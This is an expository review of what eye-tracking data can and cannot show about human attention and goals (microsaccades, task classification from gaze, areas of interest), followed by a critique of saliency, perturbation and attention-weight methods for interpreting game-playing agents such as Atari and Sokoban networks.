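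This argument depends largely on the need to see detail. Posner and his colleagues report that knowing where a simple light would appear helped people detect it just as much when it was 25 degrees from the centre of gaze as when it was half a degree away. They contrast this with earlier work in which people had to find a particular form in a cluttered display, a task that depends on sharp vision. People have to look at a label to read it or at a needle to thread it, so in tasks like these their gaze tends to follow whatever information they need next.

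People also seem reluctant to keep their attention away from their gaze for long. When Posner and his colleagues made a target likely to appear at the same location for a whole block of trials, without a new cue each time, volunteers responded no faster there than when all locations were equally likely, although they were still slower at the unlikely locations. The researchers explained this by proposing that people avoid the effort of holding their attention away from their gaze unless something prompts them on every trial.

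Still, in everyday life people sometimes look at one thing while attending to another. Benedetto and Poletti (2022), in *All eyes on attention*, give the example of a football player who watches the ball while keeping track of an approaching opponent. People may also avoid looking at something that interests them for social reasons. Kulke (2024), in *Coregistration of EEG and eye-tracking in infants and developing populations*, describes studies that recorded the gaze and brain activity of infants and young children in a waiting room with a stranger. The children avoided staring at the stranger, but their brain activity indicated that they were interested.

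The defence works best for tasks that require fine detail and give people no reason to look away. It works less well when a person can monitor something from the corner of the eye, as the football player does. It also answers only one of the two objections, because people who almost always look at what they attend to may still look at things they aren't attending to. For example, people's minds wander while they read, in everyday life as well as in the laboratory.

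### Do tiny eye movements reveal covert attention?

Covert attention may still affect eye movements. Even when people try to keep their gaze still, their eyes make small, fast jumps called microsaccades, usually of less than one degree. If these point towards whatever a person is covertly attending to, an accurate enough eye tracker could follow covert attention directly.

*Microsaccades reflect covert attention shifts* (Hafed and Clark, 2001) made an early case for the claim in its title, and the pair published a fuller study in 2002. In the 2001 work, volunteers looked at a central point while a cue directed their attention to one of four places around it. After the cue had jumped a random number of times, they had to identify the colour of a brief flash at the last place it had indicated. But the volunteers made microsaccades in only about a quarter of the trials, so even if microsaccades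 marked attention perfectly, they would have been missing from the rest.

Engbert and Kliegl reported a similar link in 2003. After a cue at the centre of the screen, microsaccades tended to point in the direction it indicated, but only for a limited time. Kliegl, Rolfs and colleagues (2009), in *Microsaccadic Modulation of Response Times in Spatial Attention Tasks*, explain that the pattern is less stable when the cue appears off to one side, with microsaccades pointing first towards the cue, then away from it, then towards it again. A researcher would therefore need to know the type of cue and the time since it appeared before interpreting a microsaccade's direction.

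These experiments link microsaccades to cues, but a cue shows only where a person has been told or prompted to attend. The link could exist even if microsaccades indicated nothing more about attention than the cue did. To test this, researchers need trials in which the cue and the microsaccade point in different directions, and an independent measure of where attention went.

*Fixational Eye Movements Are Not an Index of Covert Attention* (Horowitz, Fine and colleagues, 2007) used reaction time to measure attention. Suppose the cue points left but the microsaccade goes right. If the microsaccade shows where the person is attending, they should respond faster to a target on the right. But Horowitz and colleagues found that when the microsaccade moved away from the cue, responses were slower if it pointed towards the target. They concluded that the cues predicted behaviour and the eye movements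 did not. The design suited the question well, but the study had only three observers, two of whom were authors.

Laubrock, Engbert and others criticised the methods and found a weak relationship between microsaccades and reaction time after allowing for the effect of the cue. Horowitz and colleagues replied that such a weak relationship made microsaccades an unreliable index of attention. Kliegl, Engbert and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the relationship might be stronger. They analysed data from 112 students who had to identify sights or sounds after a cue that was correct 80% of the time.

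A correct cue made responses 54 milliseconds faster overall, but the direction of microsaccades was not consistently related to response speed. After a correct visual cue, students responded more slowly if the last microsaccade before the target pointed towards it, the opposite of what the attention account predicts. After an incorrect visual cue, a microsaccade pointing away from the target went with faster responses to visual targets and slower responses to sounds. With auditory cues, direction had no reliable effect. The results suggest that microsaccades are somehow connected to the processes behind attention, but a researcher could not have used their direction to tell where a student was attending.

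#### Evidence from brain recordings

Reaction time is an indirect measure of attention, and later studies also recorded brain activity. In 2018, Lowet and colleagues reported that attention boosted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex only after a microsaccade (a small eye movement) towards the attended object. If that were generally true, covert attention would not boost these neurons' activity without a microsaccade.

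Yu, Herman and colleagues (2022), in *Microsaccades as a marker not a cause for attention-related modulation*, tested this by recording from 68 neurons in the superior colliculus of two monkeys. This midbrain structure helps control attention and eye movements. The monkeys kept their gaze on the centre of a screen and released a joystick if a patch at the cued location changed colour. The neurons fired more when the cued patch was in the area they responded to, and this difference was larger when the monkeys detected the change than when they missed it.

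The boost in firing appeared even when the monkeys made no microsaccades, and when they made one towards the cue, the boost was there before it. But the boost was stronger around microsaccades towards the cue than around those away from it. Yu and colleagues conclude that microsaccades can be a marker of attention without causing its effects on neurons.

They offer several reasons why their results differ from those of Lowet and colleagues. The earlier study analysed microsaccades immediately after the cue, and its cue stayed on the screen near the point of fixation. Its monkeys also answered by moving their eyes to the attended object, so some of the microsaccades may have reflected preparation for the answer. This was less likely in the later study because the monkeys answered with a joystick.

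People show a similar pattern. Liu, Nobre and van Ede (2022), in *Functional but not obligatory link between microsaccades and neural modulation by covert spatial attention*, asked volunteers to remember two tilted bars, one on the left and one on the right. After the bars disappeared, a colour cue showed which one they would have to reproduce. There was nothing left to look at, so eye movements could not have given them more information. The researchers used scalp electrodes to measure alpha activity, a brain rhythm that weakens on the side of the brain opposite the attended location.

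After the cue, the first microsaccade went towards the remembered location of the cued bar in 44% of trials and away from it in 22%. In the remaining 34%, the researchers detected no microsaccade during the period when attention usually shifts. Those trials still showed the same change in alpha activity as the trials with a microsaccade towards the bar.

In a third of the trials that had a microsaccade, it went in the wrong direction. Those microsaccades would all be misleading if attention always went straight to the right bar, but some may have accurately shown that attention had briefly gone to the wrong one. When the microsaccade went in the wrong direction, the change in alpha activity was weaker than when it went in the right direction, and volunteers reproduced the bar's angle slightly less accurately, with an average error of 14.7 degrees instead of 13.7. Timing is further evidence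 of a connection between microsaccades and alpha activity. When microsaccades towards the bar came early, the change in alpha activity reached half its peak about 100 milliseconds sooner than when they came late.

Whether attention is shifting or being maintained may explain some of the earlier disagreement. van Harmelen and van Ede (2025), in *Microsaccades track shifting but not necessarily maintaining covert visual-spatial attention*, had 48 people wait between half a second and 3.2 seconds after a cue for one of two patterns to tilt. People were faster and more accurate for the cued pattern throughout, so they must have kept attending to it. During the first 200 to 600 milliseconds after the cue, when attention was shifting, microsaccades tended to point towards the cued pattern. Afterwards, this tendency weakened in one experiment and disappeared in the other, which ended a trial if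 the eyes moved more than two degrees from the centre.

This may also help explain the puzzling results of Kliegl and colleagues. Their students waited at least a second for the target, so the last microsaccade often came well after attention had shifted. The journal's reviewers called the evidence for the 2025 findings incomplete, though, partly because the study did not analyse individual trials and had no neutral cue for comparison. According to the paper, microsaccades are also not necessarily reliable on a single trial. *Attentional shifts bias microsaccade direction but do not cause new microsaccades*, another study from this line of research, helps explain why. A shift of attention makes a microsaccade more likely to go in a particular direction, but it does not produce one. The absence of a microsaccade is therefore little evidence that attention did not shift.

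Microsaccades are still useful for comparing groups of trials, particularly just after a cue, when attention is moving. Researchers needed an independent measure of attention to establish even this limited use, and the first such measure, reaction time, initially seemed to rule it out.

### What can researchers infer from gaze?

The safest conclusion from an eye-tracking record is that a person looked at or near an object, and even this depends on the equipment and the analysis. Many trackers estimate gaze from the centre of the pupil, which can shift when the pupil shrinks, so the record may show a movement that the eye did not make. Hooge and colleagues also warn that the size of the area of interest around an object can change a study's conclusions. An area that is too small misses some looks at the object, and one that is too large includes looks at its neighbours.

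Inferring attention from gaze is reasonable when a task requires detail that people can get only by looking. For example, Matzen and colleagues asked people to check one list of 36 numbered items against another, with the items spaced so that people could not easily read more than one at a time. In one version, they covered every item with a mask that lifted only when the person moved the mouse over it. Under these conditions, the order in which people inspected the items is good evidence of the order in which they attended to them, although attention moves to each item slightly before the eyes do.

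It is harder to show that someone did *not* attend to an object. A driver who never looks at a cyclist may still have noticed the cyclist out of the corner of their eye. To rule this out, researchers would have to test how far from the object a person can look and still detect or recognise it. Hooge and colleagues say that without such an experiment, researchers also don't know how large to make the area of interest.

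Gaze alone is also poor evidence that someone noticed or understood what they were looking at. Researchers need another measure to show that, such as a question about the object, a response that depends on having seen it, or, for reading, evidence that the person's gaze still varies with the content of the text.

Claims about which object attracts the most attention also depend on the statistic. Hooge and colleagues imagine an advertisement shown to 50 people. Twenty-two of them look at one part of it, after 1.33 seconds on average, and twelve look at another part, after 0.7 seconds on average. Which part attracts more attention depends on whether we count viewers or measure how soon they look. One proposed solution is to measure how long it takes for half of all viewers to look at each part, but neither part reaches half in this example. If the researchers lower the threshold to 40%, only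 the first part reaches it, so the result depends on the threshold they choose.

Why people look at something for a long time is even less certain. They tend to look longer at things they find attractive, but also at things that are cluttered, faint or hard to understand. Kulke points out that researchers have sometimes interpreted infants' longer looks as a preference for what is new and sometimes as a preference for what is familiar. The same looking time can fit either interpretation, so researchers need an experiment in which the two predict different results.

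## Can a person's task or goal be read from gaze?

A single long look can have many explanations, but the pattern of someone's looks over several seconds might still reveal what they are trying to do. Alfred Yarbus, a Russian researcher, made this idea famous. His 1967 book included one person's eye movements while viewing Ilya Repin's painting of a revolutionary coming home from exile to a family that does not expect him. The viewer first looked at it freely for three minutes, then for three more minutes after each of six instructions, such as to estimate the people's ages or remember their clothes. The viewer's eyes took very different routes each time.

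Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. The instructions again had a large effect on where people looked. When people had to estimate how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half their viewing time on him. When they had to work out what the family had been doing before he arrived, they spent about 30% of their viewing time on the children.

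Other tasks have much weaker effects. Cronin, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs*, asked 100 people to memorise some scenes and judge the beauty of others. People's eye movements were the same on average in both tasks and differed only in their timing and distribution. An instruction can therefore change gaze, but we can infer the instruction from gaze only if different instructions produce distinguishable patterns.

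### Guessing the task

Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tested whether a viewer's task can be identified from eye movements. Observers looked at old black-and-white photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks: memorising the picture, guessing its decade, judging the wealth of the people in it, or judging their social context. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to identify the task from seven features of each viewing, such as the number of fixations and the share of time spent on faces. According to *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021), the classifiers were right 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human judges who looked at traces of the eye movements also failed to identify the tasks.

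Other researchers soon got better results from the same data. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reached 34.12% accuracy with a different classifier and more features, including the locations of the first five fixations. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* also reports success, which Cole and colleagues list as 37.9%. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.6% on the same four tasks by modeling how the eyes move between regions.

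So the eye movements did contain information about the task that the first analysis had missed. But these researchers knew that simpler methods had failed, and when several teams try many methods on one dataset, some will do well partly by luck. Borji and Itti ran a fairer test on new data, recording 21 people as they looked at 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions. Their classifier was wrong about three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy of 24.21% was reliably better than the 14.29% expected from guessing.

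Coco and Keller, in *Classification of Visual and Linguistic Tasks using Eye-movement Features*, suggested that Greene, Liu and Wolfe's four tasks were too similar. They used three tasks with different demands: searching for an object, naming objects aloud and describing an object aloud. Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, had also used very different tasks. Their volunteers searched scenes, memorised scenes, read text, and moved their eyes over fake text made of block shapes.

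| Study | People | Tasks | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 12 | Search, memorise, read, scan fake text | 75% | 25% |
| Borji and Itti | 21 | Yarbus's seven, with 15 scenes | 24% | 14% |
| Coco and Keller | 74 | Search, name, describe | 84% | 33% |
| Cole and colleagues, first dataset | 124 | Search, memorise, rate | 53% | 33% |
| Cole and colleagues, second dataset | 77 | Search, memorise, rate | 54% | 33% |
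| Fačevicová and colleagues | 144 | Yarbus's seven, with his painting | 52–54% | 14% |

The highest accuracies come from the tasks that differ most, and some of those differences have little to do with people's goals. Reading moves the eyes along lines of text, so a classifier that recognises reading may only be detecting the layout of the page. Henderson and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the two tasks that used photographs, searching and memorising. Accuracy was 83% on the first day and 80% on the second, against 50% for guessing. The classifiers used only the number of fixations, how long they lasted and how far the eyes jumped between them, not where people looked. Each classifier had learned from the same person's eye movements on the same day. When the researchers trained the classifiers on one day's data and tested them on the other's, average accuracy fell to 75%, and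 results were reliably above chance for only eight of the 12 people.

Coco and Keller used the same scenes for all three tasks, but a different group of people did each one. Classifiers can often identify individuals from their eye movements, so theirs might have gained some accuracy that way, unless it was tested on people who weren't in its training data. The procedures also differed, because people who named objects had to wait a second and a half for a beep before speaking, while the others had seen a word for the target object before the scene appeared. The time before the first eye movement was enough on its own to identify the naming task with up to 79% accuracy, but this delay could reflect the procedure as much as the viewer's goal. When Cole and colleagues applied Coco and Keller's method to their own three tasks, it did no better than chance.

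Fačevicová and colleagues tested far more people and kept the painting the same, which makes theirs the strongest result on Yarbus's question. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, and people generally spent less time on the last one. A classifier that used viewing times could have recognised that task partly because people had already seen the painting six times. Randomising the task order would show how much this matters.

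### What a list of tasks leaves out

Each of these classifiers was limited to a short list of tasks that the experimenters had written and assigned, and no such list is available outside the laboratory. The 2020 paper *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* points out that most research of this kind covers cases where the researchers already know what task or strategy a person is using.

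The calculation behind the classifier in Fačevicová and colleagues' study shows why this matters. For a gaze pattern $z$, the probability of task $k$ is:

$$P(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(z)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(z)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common task $k$ is, and $f_k(z)$ is how likely the pattern $z$ is when people do that task. The sum in the denominator covers only the tasks on the list, so the tasks' probabilities always add up to 100%.

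Suppose all seven tasks are equally common, and a gaze pattern has a likelihood of 0.001 when people estimate ages and 0.0001 under each of the other six tasks. The classifier will give estimating ages a probability of 0.001 / 0.0016, or 62.5%. But the pattern is rare under all seven tasks, and the person may be doing something else, such as studying the brushwork. A researcher could program the classifier to reject unusual patterns, but it still couldn't name a goal that was missing from its training examples. It would also fail to reject a pattern that came from an unlisted goal but looked ordinary.

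Even with a complete list of tasks, a classifier can confuse those that require the same information. In Fačevicová and colleagues' study, it often misclassified remembering clothes as estimating ages, since both involve looking at the people. Cole and colleagues' network tended to label a viewing as "memorise" when its prediction was uncertain. A confident-looking label may therefore be only the classifier's default.

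An assigned task is also narrower than a goal. The students in Cole and colleagues' experiments took part for course credit. A student memorising a scene might have wanted to do well on the memory test, or only to get through the session. The classifier learned to recognise the instruction, but the data did not record why a student followed it.

### How much does one look tell us?

In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised a common argument in brain imaging, which he called reverse inference. Researchers would see activity in a brain region, recall that some mental process activates that region, and conclude that the process was taking place. This inference is weak when many other processes activate the same region. Inferring a person's goal from their gaze has the same problem.

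Suppose 20% of the people at a party want to leave. Of those who want to leave, 80% look at the exit within some period, and so do 40% of everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who looks at the exit wants to leave:

$$P(\text{leave} \mid \text{look}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.48} = \frac{1}{3}$$

With 100 guests, 16 of the 20 who want to leave look at the exit, but so do 32 of the 80 who want to stay. Guests who want to leave are twice as likely to look at the exit, yet two thirds of the guests who look at it want to stay.

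Suppose 80% of guests who want to leave look at the exit. To work out how likely it is that a guest who looks at the exit wants to leave, we also need to know how many guests want to leave and how often the others look. If 20% want to leave and 5% of the others look, the probability is 80%. If half want to leave and 40% of the others look, it is two thirds. Laboratory studies usually make every task about equally common, so a classifier's accuracy there can be a poor guide to its accuracy where one goal is rare.

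In this example, not looking at the exit is also informative. It lowers the probability that a guest wants to leave from 20% to about 8%, because only four of the 52 guests who don't look want to leave. This doesn't hold for people who can watch the exit from the corner of their eye, because they have less need to look at it directly.

Repeated looks add much less evidence about a goal when they share a cause unrelated to it. A guest who looks at the door because there is a clock above it will probably look again for the same reason. If the two looks were independent, apart from the effect of wanting to leave, they would raise the probability that the guest wants to leave to one half, but a shared cause keeps it lower.

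### Contrast or meaning?

Vision scientists have long disagreed about causes that go together in this way. According to one theory, the eyes go to places that stand out visually, for example because of their contrast or colour. Researchers have built computer models, called saliency models, that score each part of an image for how much it stands out. These scores predict where people will look and do not measure how much a pixel influences a network's output.

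Saliency models predict gaze to some extent, but the things that stand out in a photograph are often also the things that matter, such as people. *What do saliency models predict?* tested three models on 800 images and found that they did not do best at predicting where people looked without an assigned task, although researchers often use them for this.

John Henderson and Taylor Hayes tried to separate the two causes in 2017. They had people rate how meaningful small patches of scenes were and combined the ratings into "meaning maps". Both these maps and those from a saliency model predicted where other people looked, and the two kinds of map were strongly correlated. After the researchers controlled for this correlation, meaning still helped predict gaze but visual salience did not.

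The maps might have captured visual features that usually go with meaning, so this result did not settle the matter in favour of meaning. In 2021, Marek Pedziwiatr and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing scenes in which an object belonged with scenes in which it was out of place. People looked more at the out-of-place objects, but the meaning maps did not give those objects higher scores. Henderson and colleagues replied that the maps were designed to measure how much meaning each small area contains by itself, not how an object fits into its scene.

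The reply is a reasonable defence of the maps, but it also narrows what the 2017 result can show about meaning in general. Statistical control could remove only the overlap between the two measures Henderson and Hayes had chosen. Only changing the scenes themselves revealed that people were responding to a kind of meaning that neither measure had captured.

The same problem can affect much simpler claims, such as which item on a page matters most to someone. In *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, Selivanova and Krabbe (2018) tracked the eyes of ten people as they chose between descriptions of poor health. The researchers took longer looks as a sign that an item was important to the choice, and people looked longest at the lines about self-care and usual activities. But these were the second and third of five lines, and the researchers acknowledge that the lines'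 central position and longer text might explain the result. The order never changed, so the study can't separate importance from position. Shuffling the lines would have helped, as the researchers suggest.

### Measurement choices

Researchers must decide which looks count as looks at which object before they can argue about causes. In 2016, Orquin, Ashby and Clarke described choosing the size of an area of interest as a signal detection problem, a trade-off between misses and false alarms. The best size depends on the display. Hessels and colleagues reported in the same year that large areas work better with noisy recordings when a display has few objects, such as a picture of a face. In a crowded scene, large areas would overlap.

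Two studies of Repin's painting may disagree on one point because they outlined the regions of the picture differently. When people had to work out what the family had been doing, those in an earlier replication with 17 observers spent about half their time looking at the furniture, especially the tabletop. In Fačevicová and colleagues' study, they spent about 15% of their time on the furniture and about 30% on the children. The children sit right beside the table, so a small difference in the outlines could change which region many looks are counted in. That could affect whether a reader concludes that people inferred the family's activity from the objects on the table or from the children.

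It also matters whether looking time is measured in seconds or as a percentage of each person's time. During the same task, two of the 144 people gave the visitor similar shares of their time, 46% for one and 48% for the other. Their times in seconds (8.3 and 2.2) suggest very different levels of interest, but only because the first person looked at everything for longer. Classifiers trained on seconds and on percentages had similar overall accuracy (54.4% and 51.7%), but they succeeded on different tasks. The one trained on percentages recognised 63% of the viewings in which people were memorising the positions of people and objects, compared with 39% for the one trained on seconds.

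Even the number and length of fixations can change with the software settings, as Hooge and colleagues note. They also warn that once a field agrees on a way to measure something, newcomers may mistake the measure for the thing itself and stop examining the assumptions behind it. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* adds that the less directly a theory concerns eye movements, the more assumptions it needs to predict gaze. A theory of how the brain controls saccades can predict the recording almost directly, while a theory about learning or problem-solving needs several extra assumptions. In 2018, Orquin and Holmqvist reviewed such problems as threats to the validity of eye-movement research.

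One response is to give a neural network the raw recording and let it find the useful patterns. Crotty, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and eye tracking*, point out that the usual methods discard much of the data and require arbitrary decisions that could bias the results. Cole and colleagues trained a network on raw recordings, and it did about as well as many methods based on hand-picked features. But researchers can't easily tell what such a network relies on, so they may not notice if it has learned to recognise the procedure instead of the task.

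### Can gaze reveal strategic reasoning?

*Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) shows how these problems can combine even in a careful experiment. The study tested 102 students and analysed 86, excluding the rest mostly because the eye tracker had lost too much of their gaze. In groups of four, students played two strategic games in which each picked a whole number from 0 to 10. In one game, the winner was whoever came closest to 2 plus two thirds of the others' average, so picking low was better if the others picked low. In the other, the target was 10 minus two thirds of the others' average, so picking high was better if the others picked low. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose 6 in both games.

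The students saw a table with their own possible choices down the side and the others' average across the top. The researchers divided it into four regions, according to whether the student's choice and the others' average were each above or below 6. They interpreted vertical eye movements between regions as students working out their own best choice, and horizontal ones as students forming beliefs about what the others would do.

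The number of fixations did not differ significantly between the games, but students' gaze moved between regions about 15 times in the second game and 8 times in the first. Their choices were also closer to 6 in the second game. Funaki and colleagues suggest that the second game prompts more complex reasoning, because each step of thinking about the others' choices leads to the opposite side of 6.

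The table's shading is another possible explanation. The researchers had shaded the cells with the best choices to save the students arithmetic. In both games, students spent the most time in the region where both numbers were low. Many of the shaded cells were in that region in the first game, but the shaded cells were elsewhere in the second. Students whose eyes were drawn to the shading would therefore have moved between regions more in the second game, however they were reasoning. The extra looking was concentrated in the two regions that contained the second game's shaded cells, as expected under either explanation.

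Funaki and colleagues acknowledge that visual scanning and the layout of the table may account for some of the eye movements, and that eye tracking doesn't record covert attention or reasoning from memory. The gaze measures also didn't significantly predict how far a student's choice was from 6. Their interpretation could still be right, since students can reason at length and still choose badly, but it lacks one of the more direct kinds of support. Repeating the second game without the shading, or with the shading on cells that don't win, would show whether the eye movements depend on the reasoning or the shading.

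## Can an agent use information that its saliency map does not show?

An agent can use information that its saliency map does not show. Eye-tracking records have a similar limitation, though for a different reason: a person can attend to something without looking at it.

A convolutional network that plays Atari games receives every pixel of the screen at the same resolution, whereas a person has to point the fovea at whatever they need to see in detail. If a person never looks near a line of small print, we can conclude that they did not read it. A low saliency score for the ball does not show that the agent made no use of information about the ball, because the network received the ball's pixels anyway.

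Gaze is also part of a person's behaviour, so two eye trackers that disagree about where someone looked are still estimating the same thing. An analyst calculates saliency, and the calculation has no effect on how the agent plays. If a gradient map and a perturbation map disagree about the ball, both may be correct, because they measure different things. It therefore matters which kinds of information each calculation would miss.

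### Redundant cues and saturation

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two inputs, $\max(a, b)$, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. A perturbation method that removes one input at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a network that could use either object might respond little to the loss of just one.

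Relevance propagation gives a different result, which depends on how the network computes the maximum. One network might compute $a + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the inputs are equal, the second term is zero, so all the relevance goes to $a$. A network that computes $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$ always has the same output, but when the inputs are equal, all its relevance goes to $b$.

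Saturation is a problem even with a single input. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan gave this example in 2017:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero. Setting $x$ to 0 reveals its effect, because the output falls to 0, but a mild blur that lowers $x$ from 2 to 1.5 leaves the output at 1. Relevance propagation, with the rule used for the Atari profiles, also assigns no relevance to $x$, because the ReLU's output is zero and no relevance can pass through it.

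Sundararajan and his colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a fix. This method adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Starting from $x = 0$, the slope is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, so $x$ receives a score of 1. But the score depends on the baseline, and it is 0 if the path starts from $x = 1$.

| Method | $\max(a,b)$ at $a = b = 1$ | $f(x)$ at $x = 2$ |
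|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Undefined, so the software applies a convention | 0 |
| Mild blur of one input | 0 for each | 0 |
| Removal of one input | 0 for each | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | All to one input, depending on the wiring | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 in total, divided by convention | 1 |
| Removal in every order, averaged | ½ for each | 1 |

The method in the last row, the Shapley value, works for both examples. With $\max(a,b)$, removing the first input has no effect and removing the second lowers the output by 1, so each input has an average effect of ½. But the number of combinations doubles with every added object, from 16 for four objects to more than a million for 20.

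Random sampling reduces the computation this requires. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) hides random sets of image regions from a robot-control model and scores each region by the average change in the robot's action when that region is among those hidden. Suppose we apply this to $\max(a,b)$ and hide each input 30% of the time. Hiding $a$ changes the output only when $b$ is hidden too, so $a$ scores 0.3. An irrelevant third input scores 0.09, because $a$ and $b$ are sometimes both hidden along with it. The method therefore detects redundant cues, but it also gives irrelevant regions small scores.

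Saturation can also distort averages over many frames. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, measured saliency as half the squared change in the agent's action probabilities. Suppose an agent has two actions, and a blur reduces the first action's lead in score from 8 to 6. The first action's probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If a blur instead turns a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The lead falls by 2 in both cases, but the second saliency value is more than 40,000 times the first. Some difference is reasonable, because the second blur matters more for what the agent does next, but an average of these values will mostly describe moments when the agent was undecided. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this by comparing the scores before the network converts them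 to probabilities.

### Information in memory

A saliency map of the current frame covers only what is on the screen. A recurrent network also carries a hidden state from one moment to the next, so it can act on something that has disappeared. Mott and colleagues let their agents play for more than 200 frames and then blurred parts of only the last frame. If an agent's hidden state contained a ghost's position, blurring the ghost in that frame might have had little effect.

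Some of the best evidence that agents rely on memory comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several teams have studied DRC, a recurrent agent that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in planning procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes on the agent's hidden state to predict which way a box would next move from each square. The probes predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

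The researchers then edited the hidden state to change the predicted direction. The agent pushed the box in the direction they chose in 49% of cases. Some directions would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%. Another probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time. Information that a probe can read easily may therefore have little influence on the agent.

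The plan also changed when the researchers showed the agent the same screen for several steps without carrying out its moves. It became longer and more accurate. Six of these extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then edited its hidden state so that its plan appeared to exclude the short route and include the first step of the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits meant to make the agent push a box the long way worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

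These results show that the agent uses its plan, but it might not need to store the plan between steps if it can work it out again from each new screen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested this by erasing what some of the network's channels had carried over from earlier steps, while still letting the network recalculate those channels from the current screen and its other channels. Erasing the memory of 59 channels that held the plan lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

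Researchers are less sure how the agent chooses between plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* describes an agent that searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and seems to evaluate and revise its plans. The 2024 study found no internal estimate of a plan's value, which it treated as tentative evidence against the agent comparing several plans in this way. The 2025 study traced part of the mechanism. The network extends paths from both ends, negative signals travel back from obstacles along a blocked path, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones.

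All the boxes, walls and targets are visible in Sokoban, so a saliency map might mark the right objects. But it would not show the order of the moves, or which parts of the plan the agent had worked out several steps earlier. Gradients, perturbation and relevance propagation all have this limitation when the analyst applies them only to the current frame. To reduce this problem, the analyst can trace gradients or relevance back through earlier frames, or blur an object in every frame since it appeared. The analyst can also treat the hidden state as an input and report its share of the attribution, which at least shows how much the map leaves out. The problem is smaller for the Atari agents that Beylier and colleagues studied, because they have no memory beyond the four frames they receive.

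### Relations and absences

A Pong player has to move the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. A good policy may therefore depend on the difference between their heights, but an attention statistic can only divide the saliency between the two objects. Velocity causes a similar problem because it depends on the ball's position in at least two frames. The ball's total saliency combines the network's responses to position and velocity.

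All three families of saliency methods have this limitation, because they assign scores to pixels. Gradients preserve a little more information. If the output depends on the ball's height minus the paddle's, the gradients for the two heights have opposite signs, but taking absolute values removes the signs.

Relations can also inflate perturbation scores. If the output is $a \times b$ and both inputs are 1, removing either one lowers the output to 0. Each input receives a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1.

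To test whether an agent uses a relation, researchers have to manipulate that relation directly. They can move the ball and the paddle up together, keeping the distance between them the same. If the policy depends only on that distance, the agent should act as before. To test for velocity, they can move the ball in the earlier frames but not in the latest one, so that it appears to have reached the same position at a different speed.

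Mott and colleagues point out that perturbation maps also miss decisions based on something that isn't there. An agent may enter a corridor in Ms. Pac-Man because it contains no ghost. Blurring an empty corridor leaves it empty, so the map shows nothing. The experimenter has to add a ghost to see whether the agent turns back.

### Do built-in attention weights do better?

Some networks have built-in attention weights, which a researcher can read directly instead of estimating saliency afterwards. Mott and colleagues made an early attempt to use such weights to make an Atari agent easier to interpret.

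The first part of their network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations and gives each location a key $K$ and a value $V$, both lists of numbers. A second, recurrent part produces a query $q$, which the network compares with every key:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The weights $A$ add up to 1, so the answer is a weighted average of the values, and a location with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to it. The network computes four answers at once, one for each query, and chooses its action from these answers, the queries, and the previous action and reward. This restriction did not hurt overall performance. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a network without the attention mechanism.

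To test the maps, the researchers inserted a picture of an enemy fish on the left of the screen at the start of a Seaquest game, where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The shot could not destroy the fish, which was only a picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. The researchers also ran the agent on four games after setting every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Its scores stayed broadly similar, which suggests that the agent did not need the locations with small weights, but this doesn't show that every location with a large weight mattered.

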